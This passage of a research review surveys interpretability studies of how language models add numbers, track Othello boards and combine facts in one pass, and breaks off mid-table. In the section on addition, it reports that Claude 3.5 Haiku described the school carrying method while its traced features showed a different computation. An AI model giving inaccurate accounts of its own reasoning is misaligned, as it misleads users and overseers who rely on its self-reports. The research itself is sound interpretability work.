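where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the c and d values are fitted separately for each neuron. When they put these fitted values into the model and set all other neurons to their averages, performance was roughly 75% of what the same neurons achieved with their real inputs. Before layer 19 the neurons depend mostly on the terms in a and b, and from layer 19 on mostly on those in a + b.

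### The missing step

The experiments don't show how the model turns two helices into one, which is where the addition happens. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but they could not isolate this computation. It requires multiplying properties of one number by properties of the other. A single neuron in GPT-J cannot multiply two inputs, so several neurons would have to approximate each product together.

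This gap weakens the claim that all three models use the Clock algorithm. The main evidence for Pythia and Llama is that a helix of the sum fits the vectors at the last token. But a model that represents numbers as helices would presumably represent 95 as a helix however it computed the answer, even if it used a lookup table.

The fit is also weakest in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its neurons can multiply two weighted sums. They allow that the Clock could be one of several methods. Llama3.1-8B does seem to rely partly on periodic addition, since Feucht and colleagues found neurons in it that track cycles.

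Work on much smaller networks had already shown how hard it is to infer an algorithm from circles, since two different algorithms can both represent numbers that way. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described a method of adding angles in one-layer transformers trained only on modular addition, and Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock. Zhong and colleagues also found that some networks trained on this task use a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. According to a 2024 analysis by Yip and colleagues, which Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise, the Pizza's MLP converts cosines of half the total angle into cosines of the full angle by a form of numerical integration.

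### Rough size and exact remainder

A year before the helix paper, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that a model uses long waves to approximate the size of the answer and short waves to determine properties such as whether it is even. They studied GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, after further training on sums of numbers up to 260, on which it reached 99.7% accuracy.

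They tested the split by filtering waves out of the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. Without the long waves in the MLPs, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the last digit right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. The account predicts both patterns of error, which makes these results stronger evidence for it than a drop in accuracy alone.

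The short waves seem to come from pre-training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-2-small, on addition from scratch, it reached only 54% accuracy. It reached 100% when they started it with a pre-trained model's number vectors and random values everywhere else. It is less clear which components do which part of the addition. In GPT-2-XL, the attention layers do most of the exact calculation, whereas in GPT-J, the MLPs do most of the adding.

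In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model from October 2024. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of 30 million features, units that are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

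Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths for 36 + 59. On one, features for numbers near 36 and 59 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95. The researchers call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

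Neither path computes the answer alone, but together they always give the right answer if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The answer is then the number nearest the estimate that has the correct last digit. For example, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95, because 85 is further away. By the definition used so far, the two paths together are an algorithm, not a pair of heuristics, for any range of numbers where the estimate is this accurate. The method would fail for large numbers, since estimating a ten-digit sum to within 5 is almost as hard as computing it.

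The lookup feature also activates outside equations, including in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ends, and in academic citations. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

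The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards the output 9, but other features detect the coming multiplication, and the model outputs 27. We would expect this kind of reuse from a subroutine. It shows that the parts of the procedure are general, though the whole may still be a collection of them.

When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active on this version of the prompt and no sign of the school method. They think the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of how it computes the answer. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,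 and the examples they published are successes.

### The order of the steps

The rules in a bag of heuristics act in no fixed order, so a consistent sequence of steps would be evidence against that account. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) looked for such a sequence by training linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yan reports four stages, in which the probes can decode first the form of the equation, then the sum and its carries, then the individual digits of the result, and finally the output token.

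Probes could identify both the carries and the sum almost perfectly by about layer 19 of 32, but they reached high and stable accuracy on the separate digits only after about layer 28. This order differs from the school method, in which the carries come before the sum and the digits make up the answer. A probe could also detect a carry that the model never used, because the vector already contains the sum and the original numbers.

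Yan interprets the sequence as structured computation but acknowledges that probes show only correlations. The stages are evidence against simple recall of whole equations, but weaker evidence against heuristics, because later rules that build on indirect heuristics would also produce ordered stages.

### Which digits go wrong

Another way to compare the accounts is to look at the models' mistakes. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in other models of that period. Google's PaLM-2 was off by a multiple of 10 in 87% of its wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10 in all of theirs.

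The circles explain this well. Suppose the model scores each candidate by how closely it matches the total angle on each circle, adding one cosine per period with equal weight. For 36 + 59, the right answer, 95, scores 4. The number 94 scores only about 1.1, while 85 and 105 both score about 3.8 because they differ from 95 only on the circle of period 100. A little noise can therefore make either one outscore 95.

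A lost carry would also turn 95 into 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation and found that answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. The error therefore probably occurs when the model reads the helix of the sum. The final logits also tend to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why 10 too low is the more common mistake.

Carries do seem to matter in newer models that write one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to know what will carry over from the right before it has written those digits. Wen and colleagues propose that it makes a graded estimate of this quantity, which they call the carry potential:

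Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 347 + 256, the tens add to 9 and the units to 13, so Φ = 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03 and the carry is 1. An estimate 0.04 too low would give a carry of 0 and a hundreds digit of 5 instead of 6.

If the noise in the estimate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of an error is

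P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The measured error rates followed this curve fairly closely (R² = 0.80), with σ at about 0.05. At that noise level, the carry in 347 + 256 would go wrong about 27% of the time, while one with Φ = 1.5 would almost never fail.

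The school method of addition would produce a similar pattern if it sometimes lost carries. The hundreds digit of 347 + 256 depends on the carry from the units, because the tens digits add up to only 9. In 347 + 286, the tens digits add up to 12, so losing the carry from the units doesn't change the hundreds digit. Any method that sometimes loses carries will get the hundreds digit wrong more often when Φ is just above a whole number.

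The researchers also used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the model's last layer, then recombined them to get each digit. This gave 86.7% of digits correct. Substituting the true carry raised the figure to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the column sums were more reliable than the carries. But a probe for the whole-number carry was more accurate (96.8%) than one for the graded estimate after rounding down (92.1%), which would be unexpected if the graded quantity were more basic.

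In a steering test, Wen and colleagues pushed the model's last-layer vectors from the group for the answer 4 towards the group for 5, and the output changed to match. Wrong answers near the border between groups changed with smaller pushes than secure ones did. Since the last layer feeds directly into the logits, such a push would change the output under almost any account of how the model adds. The researchers acknowledge they have not located a full circuit.

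Multiplication errors look different. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. The carry formula fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74), perhaps because long multiplication adds up several partial products with much larger carries.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, since only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity. The rate was about 70% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and at chance level in a Llama and a Gemma model. In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one.

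Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the digit itself. The circle of period 2 could explain this for the last digit, which has the same parity as the whole number. The tens digit would need its own representation, which is plausible in a model that reads and writes single digits. Heuristic neurons for even and odd digits would produce the same errors. Bolton and colleagues looked only at outputs, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

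In all of these models, wrong answers tend to share some properties with the correct answer but not others. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a table of memorised equations, or with a single procedure that either works or fails completely. It fits any mechanism that computes several properties separately and then combines them, including the Clock and a bag of heuristics.

### One neuron, two descriptions

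The same neuron can be a heuristic at one level and part of an algorithm at another. For example, a neuron might activate only when its input, cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10), exceeds 0.9. The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron activates only for sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a modulo heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it among the neurons that read the helix. A similar neuron with a period of 100 would activate for sums between about 90 and 100 and look like a range heuristic.

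Both descriptions can be true, but the Clock is the stronger claim because it requires the neurons' patterns to come from a few shared periods, so that knowing some patterns helps predict the rest. A bag of heuristics can include any useful pattern. Some neurons in Llama3-8B don't fit the Clock. For example, the neuron for subtractions with a result divisible by 8 has a period that the helix lacks. For GPT-J, the shared periods and the split at layer 19 make "bag" misleading, though the central step of the algorithm is still unknown. For the Llama models, a mixture of periodic addition and other rules seems more likely than a pure Clock.

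Instead of comparing the two accounts by their labels, researchers could more fairly compare how much description each needs to reproduce a given share of a model's answers, including its wrong ones. The Clock takes four lines to summarise, but the neuron-level version that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested needs 27 fitted values for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 in all. A table of the 10,000 answers would be shorter, although it would explain nothing about the network. The case for an algorithm would be much stronger if someone could replace layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J with a short formula for adding angles and get the same answers. Researchers could test a list of heuristics in the same way. Neither team made this comparison.

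Inputs outside the trained range provide another test, because an algorithm should work on every input of its kind. The evidence is mixed. Qwen3-4B gets about 86% of the digits right in sums of three ten-digit numbers, and there are too many such sums for it to have seen more than a tiny fraction. But GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to two-digit numbers may not extend to three-digit ones. Yan also cites tests by Yang Yan and colleagues (2025) in which models that added ordinary numbers well did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes treated A + B differently from B + A. The symbol test is hard because the model has to translate the symbols as well as add, but a general method of addition should not depend on the order of the numbers.

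A cleaner experiment would remove a range of sums from the training data, for example every sum with an answer between 600 and 699, while keeping those numbers in other text. A model that adds by rotating number helices should do nearly as well on the missing sums as on others. A model that relies on a separate rule for each range should still get the last digit right but misjudge the size of the answer.

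## Local rules for the board in Othello-GPT

A board game is easier to study than arithmetic, where nobody knows in advance which intermediate quantities a model should compute. The moves so far determine the position, and the position determines the legal moves, so researchers can check whether a network represents the position and then study how it computes that representation.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, F2 is a legal move if it is empty, F3 holds an opposing disc and F4 holds one of the player's own.

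Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which players can place a disc, and its only input is the list of moves so far. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Since the moves are random, the ideal prediction assigns equal probability to all legal moves and zero to illegal ones.

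The trained network's top-ranked move is illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

### A board that researchers can read and edit

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while small neural networks used as probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes reach 99.6% accuracy if they classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent's) instead of black or white. Othello-GPT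 predicts moves for both players, and with these labels the same rule for legal moves works for both.

Both teams then changed the activations so that they represented one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Their method also worked on positions that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors just by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream.

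The network also seems to have only one linear representation of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that their probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance.

This is good causal evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose its moves. It doesn't show how the network computes the board state from the earlier moves, or the legal moves from the board state.

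### A rule about A4, B4 and C4

In July 2024, four researchers published an interim report on both steps. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that the model also learned a short algorithm.

Finding the empty squares is simple because a square fills when its move appears in the list and never empties again. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note linked to the report, describes how attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares the players have used. Working out the colour of a disc is harder because it can change many times.

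A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule the network uses for colours. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares lead from it towards the middle. "Theirs" means the player who has just moved, because the network is about to predict the opponent's reply. The rule is a reasonable guess because a move to A4 must trap at least one disc, and if B4 and C4 are filled, the trapped discs are often on this line. But they can also be along the edge or on a diagonal.

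Neuron 421 in layer 1 carries out the rule (layers are numbered from 0 to 7). Neuron 260 in layer 0 detects the move to A4 and helps activate neuron 421. Neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is still empty. When B4 is filled, three attention heads carry that information forward and switch neuron 377 off. The note does not trace the corresponding check on C4.

In the 50 games that the author examined, neuron 421 activated 44 times. Its output was correct for B4 and C4 in 37 of those games. In the other seven, at least one of the two squares belonged to the player about to move, so the neuron shifted the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction. The neuron was inactive in the remaining six games, in which B4 or C4 was empty.

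Later layers corrected all seven mistakes. In one game, a probe classified C4 as "theirs" after layer 2, gave no clear result after layer 3, and correctly classified it as "mine" after layer 4. In the other games, the probe classified the two squares correctly by layer 4 at the latest.

Even where the rule works, it is a small part of the computation. In the position where the author first found it, it accounts for 20 to 25% of the shift in C4 between layers 0 and 1. The note acknowledges that extending this to the whole board is a conjecture. Nanda and colleagues' probes reach 90.9% accuracy after the first layer, 97.2% after the third and 99% after the fifth. This fits the conjecture, since accuracy would rise this way if the network kept adding imperfect cues, but an algorithm that refined a rough estimate could produce the same curve.

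Known rules were not enough to reproduce the board in a more demanding test. *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model* (Maar, 2025) identified neurons that activate when particular discs have to change colour, but when Maar ablated all the other neurons, the network did not flip discs correctly. He also describes attention heads that attend to earlier moves at which a disc changed colour, with different heads covering different regions of the board. Singh and colleagues regard these circuits as not rule-based. "Many local rules" is therefore a plausible account of how the network gets from moves to the board, but it has only one well-traced example and a substantial part is missing.

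### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence for the second step is better. A move is legal when a certain pattern is on the board, such as F2 empty, F3 theirs and F4 mine. The 2024 team counted 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. They then looked for neurons that activate whenever the board contains any one of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes one such neuron, number 415 in layer 5, which responds to the F2 pattern and marks F2 as legal.

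The team scored each neuron by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that occur when one of its patterns is on the board, and recall is the share of the patterns' appearances that activate the neuron. Over 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, neurons above this threshold covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

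These neurons use a different kind of heuristic from the rule about A4, which is a guess that later layers sometimes have to correct. The F2 pattern guarantees that F2 is legal, and a complete list of the 1,036 patterns would give the right answer for every board. The only reason not to call that list an algorithm is that it is long and a person can replace it with one sentence about trapping discs.

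Ablating a single pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the neuron's move by an average of 1.5% when the pattern was present, and changed the probabilities of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific but weak, perhaps because other neurons support the same move. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation raised the move's probability by 15%, so the pattern neurons there lower the probability of legal moves. The team suspects that they even out the probabilities, since the ideal prediction gives all legal moves the same probability.

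Othello-GPT also uses simpler cues. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because players can rarely reach corners and edges early in a game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often has the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then there are few empty squares, and more of them are legal, so a rough rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both the board and shortcuts that bypass it.

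An error rate of 0.01% is about one illegal top choice in 170 full-length games, whereas a short program could choose legal moves without error. The 2024 team suggested that the mistakes might occur in rare positions that the local rules don't cover, but they did not check this.

### Replacing neurons with written rules

Singh and colleagues tested written rules by substituting them for neurons in Othello-GPT. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the board, the last move and the discs that had just flipped. Each tree checks at most four conditions in a row, such as whether E2 is empty. They turned the combinations of conditions that lead to high activations into a readable rule.

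In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees across several layers and left the other neurons in place. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or set them to their average activations. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

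They also tested single patterns. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one on a diagonal and one along a row, and ablated the neurons whose trees matched the first. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, where the method worked best.

| Effect on the legal move | First pattern present | Only the other pattern present |
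|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

Singh and colleagues describe this effect as 5 to 10 times stronger, but that is true only on the measures that count near-total losses of probability. The average fall in probability is only twice as large. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without the neurons that supposedly detect it. They acknowledge that the network must have other ways of finding these moves.

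A UCLA thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, looked for rules in learned features instead of neurons, using a different network that plays on a 6×6 board. Features that replaced the first MLP were often easy to describe, and 58.1% matched a decision tree with an F1 above 0.99, but by layer 5 the share was 1.8%. The trend is the opposite in Othello-GPT, where the neurons in layers 5 and 6 fit rules best. The two results don't contradict each other, because the network, units and standard all differ, but they show how much the proportion of "rules" depends on the method. The thesis attributes most of the unexplained features to gaps in its hand-made list of board properties.

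### Why the network cannot update its own board

A person who follows a game from a list of moves keeps one board and updates it after each move. A transformer can't run this short algorithm in a single pass, because each update needs the previous board. If the network finishes its board for move 29 in layer 5, the computation for move 30 can read that board only in layer 6 or later, and each further move would add another layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that a 60-move game would need about 60 layers, while Othello-GPT has eight.

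The computation for move 30 can use only partly computed information about earlier positions. One reader of the 2024 report argued that, for this reason, rules that are probably right may be close to the best this architecture allows. Even a module that decided which discs to flip would need to know their current colours, which depend on its own earlier outputs. To check for legal moves, the network would need 60 copies of even a general rule, because it has no loop to apply the rule to each of the 60 squares in turn.

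The argument is informal, and the reader admitted to not having thought very hard about alternatives. A 2022 proof by Liu and colleagues also counts against it, showing that shallow transformers can in principle track the state of any system with finitely many states, including Othello. But Othello has so many possible boards that a general construction may not fit into 25 million parameters. Nobody has shown whether a compact method exists for this network.

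If Othello-GPT had no better method available, its rules are weak evidence that training tends to produce heuristics rather than algorithms. They are stronger evidence of how much heuristics can achieve, since the network's top move is legal 99.99% of the time.

The 2024 team had a different worry, that the network is too large for its task. Networks of the same size can learn chess, which has vastly more possible games, so Othello-GPT may have room for thousands of separate rules that a typical language model would not have room for. A smaller network might have to find something more compact. It might still represent the board, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version. But a single layer leaves even less room for a step-by-step procedure, so it would be better to compare networks of equal depth and different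 widths to see whether the narrow ones share rules between squares.

### Is the board a coherent world model?

A network can produce legal moves without tracking the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always gives every column the same probability produces legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

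They propose two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different openings lead to the same board, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the openings lead to different boards, and if a continuation is legal on only one board, the model should allow it only after the opening that leads there. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model gets right. Of the continuations that the model allows after only one opening, precision is the share that are legal only on that opening's board.

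Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Othello-GPT and to a second network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. They also replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones, which they call detours, and counted how many games each network finished without an illegal move.

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.98 | 0.00 |
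| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games with no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games with 10% detours | 97% | 5% |

Othello-GPT, the network in which researchers found the rule about A4 and the pattern neurons, passes almost perfectly, so a usable world model and a bag of heuristics can coexist. "World model" describes what the network represents and how reliably its behaviour follows from that representation, while "bag of heuristics" describes how the network computes it. A network may track the board using narrow rules instead of an algorithm, so finding such rules does not show that it lacks a model of the board.

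Both networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training data. The championship set has only about 112,000 training games, and experts avoid most of the odd positions that random play produces. Coherence seems to require training examples that cover a wide range of possible positions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal turn, and a probe could read the current junction from its activations 91% of the time, but its compression precision was 0.10. When random detours replaced 1% of its turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model has a coherent map.

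In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks build on their world model when they learn something new. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to all games that reach the same position, and treat different positions differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had improved neither score.

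The networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They say the network recovers "enough of" the board for its original task, and they connect this to the bag-of-heuristics findings. One would expect this result from rules that training selected only for predicting moves.

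This doesn't overturn the earlier result for Othello-GPT. The 2025 networks were new, and their top moves were legal only about 90% of the time. The test also measures what further training builds on, not what the network uses to predict moves. Random labels make the test harsh, because a network that treats similar boards alike will score worse on telling them apart. But networks with better scores were also better at learning more natural tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs on the board.

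## Combining facts in a single forward pass

Othello-GPT gets everything it needs from the moves in its input. A language model also has to use facts that it learned in training, and some questions require two of them. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find that John Lennon performed the song, and then that he was married to Yoko Ono. Each lookup is called a hop, and Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions, is called the bridge entity.

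Two-hop questions test whether a model can combine facts it knows. A model with a general way of feeding the result of one lookup into another should answer any two-hop question for which it knows both facts. A model that has learned only particular combinations, such as a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, should fail on unfamiliar ones. The model has to answer immediately, because writing "John Lennon" first would split the question into two easy ones.

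### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure, the compositionality gap:

compositionality gap = (questions where the model gets both parts right but the whole wrong) / (questions where it gets both parts right)

If a model knows both facts for 200 questions and gets 50 of those questions wrong, the gap is 25%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) cites Press and colleagues for the finding that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3.

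The measured gap can be too small if the model takes a shortcut. For example, the answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is the United States, which is also a natural guess for any question about an American actor. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

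The gap can also be too large, because a model that answers a simple question correctly once may get it wrong when it is reworded. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as known only if the model got it right in every paraphrase they tried. This stricter rule lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Where each hop happens

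In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) searched six Llama and Pythia models for the two lookups. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

To find out which entity a vector encodes, the researchers copied it into another run of the same model, on a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the text. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the vector encoded him.

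They found the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt, usually in later layers. On questions that Llama 3 8B got right, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 of 32 on average, and the answer at layer 13.5. In between, attention heads carry information from the last token of "Imagine" to the last token of the prompt.

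Biran and colleagues attribute the failures to timing. The second lookup has to happen in layers that contain the fact about Lennon's spouse. If the bridge appears too late, the remaining layers may not contain that fact. The table shows the average layers at which the bridge first became readable and at which they first detected important information moving to the last token.

| Model | Bridge readable, right answers | Information moves, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Information moves, wrong answers |
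|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.1 | 29.2 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 9.3 |

When the models answer correctly, the bridge is always readable before the information moves. In three of the six models, this order is reversed for wrong answers, which may mean the information moved before the first lookup had finished. The other three models keep the normal order even when they answer incorrectly, so this timing can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is also uneven because, for wrong answers, the researchers counted any change in the model's text after they blocked attention as a sign of information moving.

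A second experiment, called back-patching, tests the explanation more directly. The researchers take a vector from a later layer, insert it at the same position in an earlier layer, and run the model from there, so it uses some of its layers twice. For 32 to 66% of the questions the model had failed, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

A model with 32 layers offers 496 such choices, so some of the successes may be luck. But the successes cluster in particular layers, so luck probably doesn't explain most of them. The researchers had to know the answer to tell which choice worked, and they don't present back-patching as a practical method.

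If the explanation is right, a transformer has to store many facts twice because, like Othello-GPT, it has no loop that would let it reuse a single copy. For example, it needs "Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" in its early layers for direct questions, and again in later layers for questions that identify Lennon through a song.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a two-hop question, using the same feature-based method they had applied to 36 + 59. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

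Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-city features activate features that favour "Austin".

When the researchers then suppressed the Dallas features in this chain, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" instead left the Texas features largely the same, but the model's answer was no longer a capital.

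The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers ran the model on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned only Dallas.

The second lookup must take its input from the features for the state, whichever state that is, because a stored link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this result. The researchers also swapped in places that are not US states, and in some of these cases they had to activate the new features more strongly. The lookup therefore seems to work for other places too, but best for US states.

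Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step path, and both can raise the logit of "Austin" at the same time. The example is a single question about very familiar places, and plenty of training text must mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together. It shows that a model can perform two real steps in a single pass, but not how often it does so with facts that rarely appear together.

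### What the training text has to contain

Researchers can't easily check which facts appeared together in the training data of a commercial model. Karmim and colleagues avoided the problem by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy.

The researchers divided the people into two groups, putting each person in the same group as their friends and enemies. The training text gave single facts about everybody, but it included two-hop statements, such as when somebody's friend was born, only for the first group. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about three-quarters of the first group, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the second group. The table gives accuracy for four of the nine kinds of training text they tried.

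| Two-hop statements in the training text | First group, one hop | First group, two hops | Second group, one hop | Second group, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Name the friend | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Leave the friend's name out | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and structured data | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Nothing raised two-hop accuracy for the second group above 2%. In the last row, the model got 82% of the single facts about that group right, so it should have answered about two-thirds of the two-hop questions if it could join facts reliably. A Llama-style architecture gave the same result. Three-hop accuracy was also at most 2%, even for the first group.

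Karmim and colleagues conclude that models can't join facts about people who never appear in a combination during training, and that training on combinations produces associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable method. Even the 76% may overstate how much joining happens, because a statement that gives the birthday of Ana's friend without naming the friend can be stored as one more fact about Ana. Statements that name the friend spell out how the two facts connect, but they didn't help at all on their own.

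Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the roles of the two facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts, each of which appeared on its own in training. Some of them, here called practised facts, also appeared in two-hop examples. The researchers then tested the transformer on combinations of facts it had never seen.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
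|---|---|---|
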